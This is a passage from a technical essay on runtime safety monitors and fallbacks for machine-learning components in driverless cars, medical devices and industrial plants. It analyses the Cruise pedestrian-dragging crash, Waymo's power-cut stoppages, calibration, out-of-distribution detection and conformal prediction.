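- **Validity:** the safety software is working in conditions where the other two assumptions hold.

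The proof covers the three possible results. If the algorithm returns the original or revised proposal, that proposal passed the check, so it satisfies the constraints because the verification is sound. If the algorithm returns the safety layer's own action, that action satisfies the constraints because the system is in the safe set.

The theorem is weaker than it looks, because the safe set is invariant only under the safety layer's own action. Suppose the constraints forbade only a collision in the next tenth of a second. A car moving at 15 m/s, 22 m from a wall, could still stop in time, but holding its speed would also pass the check. It would then be 20.5 m from the wall, less than the 21.75 m it needs to stop, and no safe action would exist. Adding a constraint that the next state must also be in the safe set fixes this. The car's monitor does something similar by checking for collisions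 over the whole time the car needs to stop. The theorem also leaves out the time needed for a second proposal, and at 15 m/s the car moves 1.5 m closer to the wall every tenth of a second.

The learned layer also sends information to the safety layer, which safety standards normally prohibit. Bansal and colleagues argue that the safety layer may use an output, such as lane detection, that neither feeds into the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores those farther away. They rule out any input that also feeds the learned obstacle detector, because one fault could then mislead both that detector and the safety layer's own.

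They tested this part in the CARLA driving simulator by making the learned driver miss a parked obstacle, with 10 runs for each design:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle near the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

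The design clearly reduced unnecessary stops. Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety by themselves, since they are compatible with a collision probability of up to 26%. The safety claim depends mainly on the proof, which covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away and assumes that the sensors work.

The learned driver in CARLA could not accept constraints, so the team tested the requests for a new proposal in a different simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 routes. Nobody has yet tested both directions of communication in one car.

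The argument for using lane information is less convincing than the results. Bansal and colleagues point out that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway, like one with faulty brakes. But their definition of independence only requires that neither the lane output nor the obstacle output feeds into the other. In the simulated car, one network produced both from the same sensor data, so low sun could make it miss an obstacle and misplace the lane at the same time. The safety layer might then ignore an obstacle directly ahead. By the paper's formulas, if each fault has a 50% chance of spreading at each step, a double fault leads to failure in 50% of cases with Perception Simplex, 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 75% with no safety layer.

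### Hazards that nobody has written down

A monitor protects only against hazards that somebody has put into a formula. Perception Simplex would not have stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses, because a car can pass a bus without hitting anything. It wouldn't have kept the car in San Antonio out of the flood either. In a similar example from Bansal and colleagues, a deer jumps in front of the car. Once the learned layer detects the deer, the safety layer stops braking, even if the car then hits it. They defend this choice by arguing that hitting the deer may be better than swerving into traffic, and that the safety layer can't determine which is worse.

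Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested a Simplex collision monitor by giving a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. In 108 runs, the monitor detected none of these faults, and the car completed its mission in 44% of runs, the same as with no monitor. When they added mission rules and predicted whether each command would break them, the car completed its mission in 73% of runs, and the share of runs with restricted-area violations fell from 31% to 15%.

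This experiment supports the usual reply that engineers can add a rule whenever they discover a hazard, but the simulated monitor already had the locations of the restricted areas. A rule such as "stay stopped while the stop arm is out" works only if the car can recognise a stop arm, which normally takes a learned component. Obstacles are easier because geometry alone is enough to detect them.

Changing the environment can sometimes remove the need for recognition. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, suggest keeping cars in lane with a cable under the road that simple sensors can follow. A school bus could transmit a radio signal when its stop arm is out. Such measures are reliable only where someone has installed and maintained the equipment, so they suit a mine or a bus route better than a national road network.

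### Wrong models and poor visibility

The proofs hold only if the model is right. On a slippery road, where the brakes deliver 2 m/s² instead of 6, the car in the braking example needs 59 m to stop from 15 m/s. Weather also affects the sensor. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100. A range of 75 m would then fall to 7.5 m in haze. The safe speed changes a great deal:

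| Conditions | Certain detection | Braking | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and dry | 40 m | 6 m/s² | 20.7 m/s |
| Clear and slippery | 40 m | 2 m/s² | 12.3 m/s |
| Haze, dry | 7.5 m | 6 m/s² | 8.4 m/s |
| Haze, slippery | 7.5 m | 2 m/s² | 5.1 m/s |

Designers can allow for errors by assuming the worst plausible values. For small errors, *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system may leave the original safe set but stays within a slightly larger one. A designer can therefore draw the original set with a margin. This works for a gust of wind or a slightly worn brake pad. It doesn't help if the lidar returns nothing from a very dark or transparent surface, because the monitor then has no obstacle to keep a margin from.

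Runtime assurance makes safety depend on a short list of assumptions that engineers can test. For example, they can measure how well a car brakes on wet roads and program it to slow down when visibility drops. They have no comparable list for the network itself, which may fail for unknown reasons.

### What caution costs

A monitor that discards every action it can't verify also discards good ones. Winther and Fredriksen point out that monitoring a learned component's outputs limits what the component can do, because any output classed as unacceptable is rejected, even if it is better than a conventional controller's. They see more promise in monitoring the system's state and intervening as late as possible. Many systems change slowly enough to allow this.

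They also argue that when an independent safety function is already in place, a badly behaved learned component causes a reliability problem rather than a safety problem. It triggers the safety function too often, which stops the system unnecessarily. To limit these stops, they would add a second monitor that returns control to the plant's old controller before the safety function has to act. The learned component could even keep learning in service, because the safety argument doesn't depend on what it has learned.

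This is a good argument for a plant with a proven shutdown system, where an unnecessary trip mainly means lost production. It is weaker for a car, because stopping suddenly on a motorway with a lorry close behind is itself a hazard. How much harm an unnecessary intervention does depends on whether the system has a safe state to go to.

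## What should the system do once it detects an error?

When a monitor rejects a learned component's output, a fail-safe design puts the system in a state in which the hazard is gone, usually by stopping or switching off. A fail-operational design keeps the system working, perhaps more slowly or with fewer functions, because stopping would be dangerous, as it would be for an aircraft in flight. The system can also hand control to a person. Another option is for the operator to narrow the operational design domain in advance. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) describes how Waymo did this by limiting its cars' access to areas prone to flash floods.

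A fail-operational system needs a second way to do its job, but often only for a short time. Suppose a car's backup driving computer fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, which is far too often for everyday driving. If the car needs the backup for one minute to reach a lay-by, the chance of a dangerous failure in that minute is about 1 in 600,000. On an airliner three hours from an airport, the same backup would have about a 1 in 3,300 chance of failing before landing, so an airliner needs a much more reliable one.

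### When is it safe to stop?

When an automated vehicle cannot continue, its usual fallback is a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a stop at the roadside. The term comes from SAE International's standard vocabulary for vehicle automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the condition does not guarantee minimal risk, only that the vehicle has stopped in a stable way to reduce the risk of a crash. The remaining risk depends on where the vehicle stops, and is much higher in the fast lane of a motorway than on a quiet street.

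A car can choose where to stop only while enough of it still works. Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, ranked its cars' malfunctions on a five-level scale, which appears in a crash investigation released by Cruise (2024):

| Level | Malfunction | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault that needs servicing | Carry on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
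| 3 | Fault that puts the ability to drive at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually on a backup system, steering away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

The worse the damage, the worse the place where the car stops. The scale also covers only malfunctions, so it leaves out cases where every part works but the software has misjudged the situation.

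### The Cruise crash

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, reconstructed the next few seconds from the car's data.

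The software had detected the woman and tracked her correctly for half a minute. A learned model predicted that she would leave the lane before the Cruise car arrived, so the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in the lane. The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan then became consistent with a collision, but the planning software checked only for conflicts with the Cruise car's path.

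The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. By then, the Cruise car's software was tracking her only intermittently. The car braked for an unidentified object a quarter of a second before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

Exponent concludes that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision. But Exponent also calculates that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided her. The two findings are hard to reconcile, because the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that command would have been needed. Exponent's conclusion that a human driver would probably have hit her too is more convincing, because drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and, at that speed, about another second to brake.

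### Why did the car move again?

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath it, and 0.05 seconds later it started moving again to pull over.

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly from the type of object and which side of the car it hit. In this case, the response to a frontal impact would have been an emergency stop, and the response to a side impact was to pull over in the outermost lane. The software worked out the side from the object's tracked position just before contact. At that moment, the lidar had a view of little more than the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software inferred a side impact.

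The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software rejected the location and drove on. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them.

The car stopped because it detected that its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others and treated this as a malfunction. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) reports that she survived with severe injuries.

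Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, and Koopman treats the case as a functional insufficiency. The software had detected the collision, and it treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person. A rule to stay still after hitting a possible person would have needed no further information. Cruise instead made the decision depend on the exact position of a person at the bumper, where the sensors had a poor view.

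Cruise said in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that its updated software would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles, so road testing would probably not have revealed the problem. Nobody could be expected to foresee this exact sequence of events, but anyone analyzing the pullover itself should have asked what happens if somebody is under the car.

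Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after any collision. He suggests that the designers might not have wanted this wait because Cruise had faced heavy criticism for cars that stopped and blocked traffic.

### The San Francisco power cut

When a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 turned off traffic lights at major junctions, Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street, hazard lights flashing, when they should have moved. The power cut affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

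The cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff before it crossed. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was new, and they had caused no trouble in smaller power cuts. This time, so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, had the cars pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in batches.

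The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) treats the incident as a warning about cars that lose contact with remote staff, whereas Waymo blames only the number of requests. Reducing the number of requests does not help a car that has no connection.

Waymo corrected this by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively", which presumably means with fewer requests. This may make the crossings riskier, depending on how often the staff had been overruling the cars, which Waymo doesn't report. If the staff nearly always agreed with the cars, the requests added delay and very little safety. The correction also covers only power cuts, so another emergency could still make hundreds of cars ask for help.

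### Many cars falling back at once

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose a fleet of 800 cars has 20 remote assistants who each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car asks for help once an hour, the assistants get about 13 requests a minute, and hardly any car has to wait.

Now suppose that, in a power cut, each car sends a request after every 10 minutes of driving. With all 800 cars moving, the staff get 80 requests a minute, twice what they can handle. The queue grows until only 400 cars are still driving, which together send 40 requests a minute. The other 400 are stopped, each for about 10 minutes. If the cars drove for 20 minutes between requests, the staff could just about keep up.

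A single car that waits 30 seconds at a junction is a nuisance, but other drivers can go round it. When half the fleet stops, there may be no way round, even for a fire engine. An engineer who analysed only one car would have missed this problem. Axios raises the possibility that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze during an earthquake, flood or fire, when emergency crews most need clear streets.

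Robotaxis can also block each other. The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School noted that some blocked others during the power cut. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car as independent.

The operator could give each car a default action for when no assistant answers within a set time, such as leaving the traffic lane if the car hasn't hit anything. This would probably be cheaper than hiring enough assistants for the busiest day in a decade. The operator could also stop sending cars into a district once several have stopped there.

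### Fallbacks in medicine and industry

Medical devices sometimes have a simpler fallback. An automated insulin pump, for example, adjusts its dose using readings from a glucose sensor. If the readings become implausible, the pump can return to a preset rate that a clinician chose for the patient. This is better than switching off, because a patient who makes no insulin needs a steady supply. But the preset rate isn't always safe. Insulin keeps working for hours, so a pump that has just delivered too much may need to pause before returning to that rate.

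When a surgical navigation system detects an error, a blank screen is safer than a plausible position that is a few millimetres wrong, because the surgeon can see that the system has failed. The surgeon can then often continue by sight and knowledge of anatomy, as surgeons did before such systems existed.

Alhazmi contrasts driverless metro lines, where the fallback is to stop the train, with chemical plants, which are harder to make safe by stopping. Shutting down and restarting a plant takes it through unusual temperatures, pressures and flows, and process-safety incidents concentrate in these transitions. He therefore counted even an orderly shutdown as a failure in his simulated trials of language models.

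The plant can often keep running at lower output instead of tripping, which is fail-operational behaviour. In the scenarios where basic control would have led to a trip, the main model ran one reactant feed about 19% below the level used by the plant's specially engineered controller, and peak pressure was slightly lower. The automatic trip is still necessary as a last resort, because a restart is less dangerous than a burst reactor.

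### What a fallback needs

A fallback must be reachable in time, must not rely on the component that failed, and must have a hazard analysis of its own.

Detecting an error late can be as bad as not detecting it. In their driving simulations, Tsai and Hariri also tried a monitor that checked only whether the car was breaking a mission rule at that moment. It detected faults in 41% of runs, but the car completed its mission no more often than with no monitor, because the intervention often came too late. Handing control to a person can also take too long. At 15 m/s, a car travels 30 to 45 metres in the two to three seconds that a driver needs to respond to a surprise, so the driver can't respond in time to avoid an obstacle 25 metres away.

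The Cruise car pulled over using the same tracking that had lost the woman, so it repeated the mistake. The wheel check used different sensors and stopped the car without any information about her. Similarly, an insulin pump's preset rate doesn't depend on a glucose reading. Waymo's requests for confirmation relied on remote staff and a mobile network, and a power cut can overload both.

The hazard analysis has to cover each situation in which the system might use the fallback. Staying still was right for the Cruise car but wrong for many of Waymo's, so neither "always stop" nor "always pull over" would have worked in both cases. The software could have distinguished the two cases by checking whether the car had just hit something, which Cruise's software detected correctly. In a plant, the analysis also has to cover the side effects of switching to the fallback. In one of Alhazmi's simulated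 runs, activating a protective control disturbed the liquid levels in the plant's vessels, and the model had to cut production in stages to keep the levels within limits while the control took effect.

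## Can a learned component tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A fallback helps only if something triggers it in time. A geometric check can do this when there is an obstacle in the road, and *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* describes conventional software that decides when a taxiing drone should stop relying on a neural network. But nobody can write a simple rule for whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, so designers also try to get a warning from the learned component itself, or from a second model trained to predict the first one's mistakes.

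Most classifiers output a probability with each label, usually called the confidence. If the confidence were low whenever the label was wrong, the system could switch to its fallback when the confidence fell below some threshold.

### Accurate but overconfident

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the images it labels with 90% confidence, it should label 90% correctly. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) writes this as P(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *P̂* = *p*) = *p* for every *p*, where *Ŷ* is the model's answer, *Y* the right answer and *P̂* the confidence.

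A model can be accurate without being calibrated. Suppose a network labels 10,000 images:

| Confidence | Images | Correct | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,000 | 8,820 | 98% |
| 90% | 600 | 420 | 70% |
| 60% | 400 | 160 | 40% |

The network is right on 94% of the images, but its average confidence is 96.9%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, known as the expected calibration error, is 2.9 percentage points. Even with an average gap this small, the top row contains 180 errors, twice the 90 that an engineer would expect from 99% confidence.

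A common repair is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by one number before converting them to probabilities. Engineers choose the number using labelled images kept out of training. The method changes the network's confidence but not its answers. The National Academies point out that it needs very little data, and that a car could keep adjusting its predictions of other road users' paths, because the true path is known a few seconds later.

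However, a model that gave 94% confidence for every image and was right on 94% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for finding its errors. A warning signal also has to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The AUC measures this, as it does for sepsis models.

Neural networks can be overconfident or underconfident. They tend to be more overconfident than the models they replaced, despite being more accurate, according to *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026). But *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that several newer image networks were underconfident on data like their training data. Recalibration helped on that data, but under distribution shift it helped less and sometimes made the confidence estimates less accurate. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested general-purpose models that answer questions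 about medical images and found them overconfident in every condition. A hospital therefore has to measure calibration on its own patients, because it can't assume in advance which way a model's confidence will be off.

### Noisy input and missing knowledge

A model can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the input, such as a scan blurred by a patient's movement. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, for example on a rare type of tumour. Both examples are from *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*. A better scanner reduces aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data reduces epistemic uncertainty.

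The distinction also affects what a system should do. If a car's vision software cannot identify an object 100 m ahead, the National Academies recommend that the car slow down and move closer, which may give a clearer view. If the training data included no objects of that kind, a clearer view may only produce the same wrong label with higher confidence. For a novel object that might move, the Academies recommend a very large safety margin.

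A classifier's ordinary confidence mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty. Its probabilities must add up to 100% across the labels it was trained on, so it still gives an object of an unknown kind one of those labels, sometimes with a probability of 99%.

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, engineers can train an ensemble, which is several networks for the same task with different random starting values. The networks tend to agree on inputs that resemble their training data and to differ elsewhere. Suppose four networks estimate the probability that a dark shape is a pedestrian:

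| Shape | Four probabilities | Average | Total uncertainty | Part due to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but blurred | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Unfamiliar | 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.71 bits |

Total uncertainty here is the entropy of the average probability *p*, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). The disagreement is the total uncertainty minus the average entropy of the individual networks (0.29 bits in the second row). Both shapes have the same average probability, so a designer who looked only at that would miss the difference between them.

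Four networks need four times as much computing as one. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, needs less computing. It runs one network several times, with different random parts switched off each time. With either method, agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is right. If the training data contained no examples of a tumour type, all four networks may make the same mistake.

### Is an unfamiliar input a wrong answer?

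Out-of-distribution detection instead looks for inputs unlike the training data. One simple detector stores the network's internal representation of each training image. It then measures how far a new image's representation is from the nearest stored ones and raises an alarm if the distance is large.

The National Academies explain that such detectors can miss unfamiliar inputs because a network learns to represent only the features its training task requires. If it learned to tell cars from lorries using upright vehicles, it may have no feature for which way up a vehicle is. A lorry lying on its side could then have almost the same internal representation as an ordinary lorry, and the detector would measure only a short distance between the two.

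Unfamiliarity is also a poor predictor of error, because networks make many of their mistakes on ordinary images. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested this with YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on 2,693 everyday photographs of people. A photograph counted as unsafe if YOLOv8 missed anybody in it. Three standard out-of-distribution detectors separated unsafe photographs from safe ones with AUCs between 0.53 and 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

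Their own monitor learns from examples of the detector's misses. It compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and rejects the photograph if the two don't match. Its AUC was 0.93. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in all the photographs. With the monitor's threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted, but still missed about one in six.

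The monitor was much less helpful on unfamiliar images. In photographs with rain, snow or fog, gating raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, including sketches and tattoos, the average rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images, but its results table contradicts this.

### Missed road users in real driving data

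*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested a monitor under harder and more realistic conditions. The detector used lidar recordings from real traffic, and the monitor had to flag each frame in which the detector missed a road user up to 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side. The monitor was a small network that received statistics about the detector's internal activity over four frames, or 1.5 seconds. Of the 6,019 test frames from 150 scenes, 918 contained a miss.

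The detector's own confidence did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.44. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and so are more likely to include one that the detector recognises with high confidence. Its confidence in the objects it has found is weak evidence of whether it has missed another. A distance-based novelty detector reached 0.62, and the new monitor, which uses four frames, reached 0.70. A matching single-frame monitor reached 0.69, so the extra frames helped only a little.

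An AUC of 0.70 is hard to use in practice. Applying the reported false-alarm rates to the test set gives approximately these numbers:

| Share of faulty frames caught | Good frames with a false alarm | Faulty frames caught | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 459 | 1,219 | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 734 | 2,561 | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 826 | 3,275 | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 872 | 3,872 | 18% |

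A miss occurs in 15% of all frames, and an alarm at the strictest setting raises the probability only to 18%. A car that braked at every alarm would brake almost constantly. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present their monitor as a computationally light signal to combine with other evidence, not as a standalone safety mechanism. It runs in less than a fifth of a millisecond on an ordinary processor, excluding the time to extract the statistics.

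The test may slightly understate the monitor's usefulness, because many of the 918 misses were probably harmless. A road user was also labelled as missed if the detector placed it more than 3 m from its true position. A monitor might do better at finding only the misses that could lead to a collision, but the experiment doesn't test that.

### Abstaining

In selective prediction, the model abstains when its uncertainty is too high, and a person or a fallback decides. Coverage is the share of cases in which the model gives an answer. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among those answers, but it also lowers the coverage. The network in the first table would give these results:

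| Abstains below | Coverage | Errors among its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 6.0% |
| 70% confidence | 96% | 3.8% |
| 95% confidence | 90% | 2.0% |

The network cannot get its error rate below 2% this way, because the remaining 180 errors have the same confidence as the 8,820 correct answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) credits Geifman and El-Yaniv with a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the error rate below a target with high probability. The method cannot separate errors from correct answers that have the same uncertainty score.

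Breast cancer screening is a promising use, because radiologists already read every scan and can take the uncertain ones. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study of 41,469 past examinations. The researchers set thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The software classified examinations alone when its certainty was high, and two radiologists read the rest.

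The software was certain in 38% of examinations. Its AUC was 0.96 in those and 0.87 in the others, so its uncertainty identified the harder cases. The combined strategy found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read every examination, and recalled about the same number of women. In the test half, the software would have dismissed with certainty one woman whose cancer was found at screening. The two radiologists had also disagreed about her scan.

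The choice of uncertainty measure mattered. Sarah Verboom, who led the study, said the predicted probability of cancer is not always a good guide to certainty because networks tend to be overconfident. The team instead used the entropy of the average score for the most suspicious region. The study applied the strategy to old records, so it can't show whether radiologists would read as accurately if they saw only the difficult cases. Verboom calls for a prospective trial.

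A car can't refer a hard case to an expert, as a medical imaging system can refer a scan to a radiologist. If the car's vision software abstains at 15 m/s, the car still has to act within about a second, and it has the same options as in any other fallback.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers with a known error rate. It works with any model, including a badly calibrated one. With a permitted error of 1%, the steps are:

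1. Collect 999 labelled cases that were not used in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each case a score for how badly the model did, for example 1 minus the probability it gave to the true label.
3. Sort the scores and take the 990th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new case, include every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the 990th score is 0.95. The prediction set for a new image then contains every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 5%. If the network gives 80% to "pedestrian", 15% to "cyclist", 4% to "statue" and 1% to "pole", the set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and a driving system could plan for both.

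In general, with *n* calibration cases and a permitted error α, the threshold is the score at position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them was equally likely, the score of the new case's true label is equally likely to fall at any position when ranked with the 999 calibration scores. The prediction set leaves out the true label only if its score is among the 10 highest, and the chance of that is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

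The set is therefore guaranteed to contain the true label with a probability of at least 99%, averaged over new cases and possible draws of the calibration cases. For a single draw of 999 independent cases, the long-run error rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%.

Average coverage can hide dangerously low coverage in one group. Suppose 90% of patients have a common form of a disease and the sets cover 99.9% of them, but cover only 90.9% of patients with a rare form. Overall coverage meets the 99% target, but the set is wrong for one in 11 patients with the rare form. Similarly, a car could meet the target on average across all roads but miss it on every unlit road. *Beyond Heuristics* makes this point about chemicals, where a model's coverage can be above the target for drug-like compounds and below it for pollutants while its overall figures look valid.

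The 1% also doesn't apply separately to sets with a single label, which are the ones a system is most likely to act on. If half of the sets are so large that they always include the correct label, and the other half have a single label, the single-label answers can be wrong 2% of the time.

Exchangeability is hard to satisfy for a vehicle. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 999 frames from one sunny trip are closer to one case than to 999, and they provide no evidence about fog. A very low error rate also requires a great deal of data. For a permitted error of one in a billion, an engineer would need at least 999,999,999 calibration cases. With fewer, the position given by the formula doesn't exist, and only a set containing every label satisfies the guarantee.

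### What happens at another hospital?

Several medical studies have tested conformal prediction on data from other sources. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* describes a pancreatic cancer classifier intended to reach 95% coverage. On a different group of patients, none of four conformal methods exceeded about 85%, even with a correction for the difference between the groups. The error rate was about three times the permitted 5%, and a doctor could not have known this from the output.

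Recalibrating on local data can fix much of the problem. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* used 1,000 images from an outside dataset to set new thresholds and another 1,000 from the same dataset to test them. Coverage was 94.6% for a target of 95%, and 90.2% for a target of 90%. The predictions were more ambiguous, though, with 6.4% of the sets at the 95% target containing two or more cell types, compared with none on the original data. Recalibrating with so few images fits the National Academies' advice that calibration needs comparatively little data, provided the data closely resemble what the system will encounter in use. A hospital can collect 1,000 such cases, but it has to collect new ones when it changes its scanner.

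Even without recalibration, conformal prediction can find many errors. In *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, a lymphoma classifier got 129 of 789 outside samples wrong, and conformal prediction flagged 112 of those as uncertain. How much that helps depends on how many of the 660 correct answers it also flagged. Large prediction sets are a known problem. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* studied cervical cell abnormalities and found that the sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones, which a clinician would then have to rule out.

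### FAME and the missing 6.5%

The Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment (FAME) checks a network's outputs over time against a written rule. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested it on a simulated car with a camera and a pedestrian detector. The rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 m to be detected with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

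The tests covered 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, low sun or partly hidden pedestrians. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios. In the difficult ones, the detector broke the safety requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). In one of those 29, glare made the detector lose a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor flagged the failure because a tracked pedestrian had disappeared without leaving the area.

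The 6.5% miss rate comes from two missed failures out of 31, so few that the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 21% (a 95% confidence interval). If each detector failure counts as a demand on the monitor, 6.5% would fall in the band for SIL 1, but 21% would be too high even for SIL 1. The false-alarm result is similarly uncertain. Yang and Wang calculate that zero false alarms in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%, or one unnecessary intervention in every 28 scenarios.

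Both misses happened because the detector labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence, and the rule covered only objects classified as pedestrians. The monitor would probably miss every failure of this kind, so its miss rate on real roads depends on how often they occur there. Treating 6.5% as a random chance of missing any given failure is therefore misleading. The rule would also miss a pedestrian whom the detector never finds.

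Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose an extra rule that the detector must never label an actual pedestrian a "statue". Checking this rule requires knowing who is a pedestrian. A simulator provides this information, but on a road the detector is supposed to supply it. The rule could therefore help with retraining but couldn't run in the car without another source of information.

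The 93.5% figure probably also overstates how well the monitor works, because the researchers used the same safety requirement to build the monitor and to define a failure. The result shows that the monitor can usually recognise violations of that requirement from the detector's outputs, but not how many dangerous situations the requirement covers.

### An assumption nobody can check in advance

A learned monitor can miss things absent from its training data, just as FAME missed what its rule didn't cover. Engineers can estimate how often this happens by removing a known kind of object, such as motorcycles, from the training data and measuring how often the monitor flags it as novel. By repeating this with more kinds of object, they can extrapolate to an expected error rate. But the estimate holds only if future novel objects resemble the ones they removed. According to the National Academies,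 the validity of learned components rests on assumptions, particularly about novelty, that "cannot be checked prior to deployment". Collecting more novel examples doesn't solve this, because engineers would normally train on them, and then they would no longer be novel.

The same committee nevertheless wants every learned component to have its own novelty detector. This is reasonable because an imperfect detector can still lower the risk, as long as the safety calculation includes its misses. Suppose that once every 1,000 hours, a car's network makes an error that would cause a crash. If a detector catches 80% of these errors and the fallback then works 95% of the time, the car crashes about once every 4,200 hours. If the detector catches only 40%, the car crashes about once every 1,600 hours.

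The calculation should also include false alarms. If one unnecessary stop in 5,000 leads to a crash, a monitor that stops the car needlessly every 10 hours adds one crash every 50,000 hours, which hardly matters. At 10 unnecessary stops an hour, it adds one crash every 500 hours, and the car would be safer without the monitor. A monitor that often raises false alarms can still be useful if they trigger a milder response, such as slowing down slightly.

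The difficult part is choosing the catch rate. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor cut the share of people missed in accepted images by 56.6% on familiar photographs but by only 15.6% in bad weather. An engineer who used the first figure for a car in fog would overstate the benefit more than threefold. It is prudent to use the rate measured in the worst conditions the system may enter, and to assume that the monitor catches no errors of a kind on which nobody has tested it.

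## How much protection do a second sensor, a second model or a human add?

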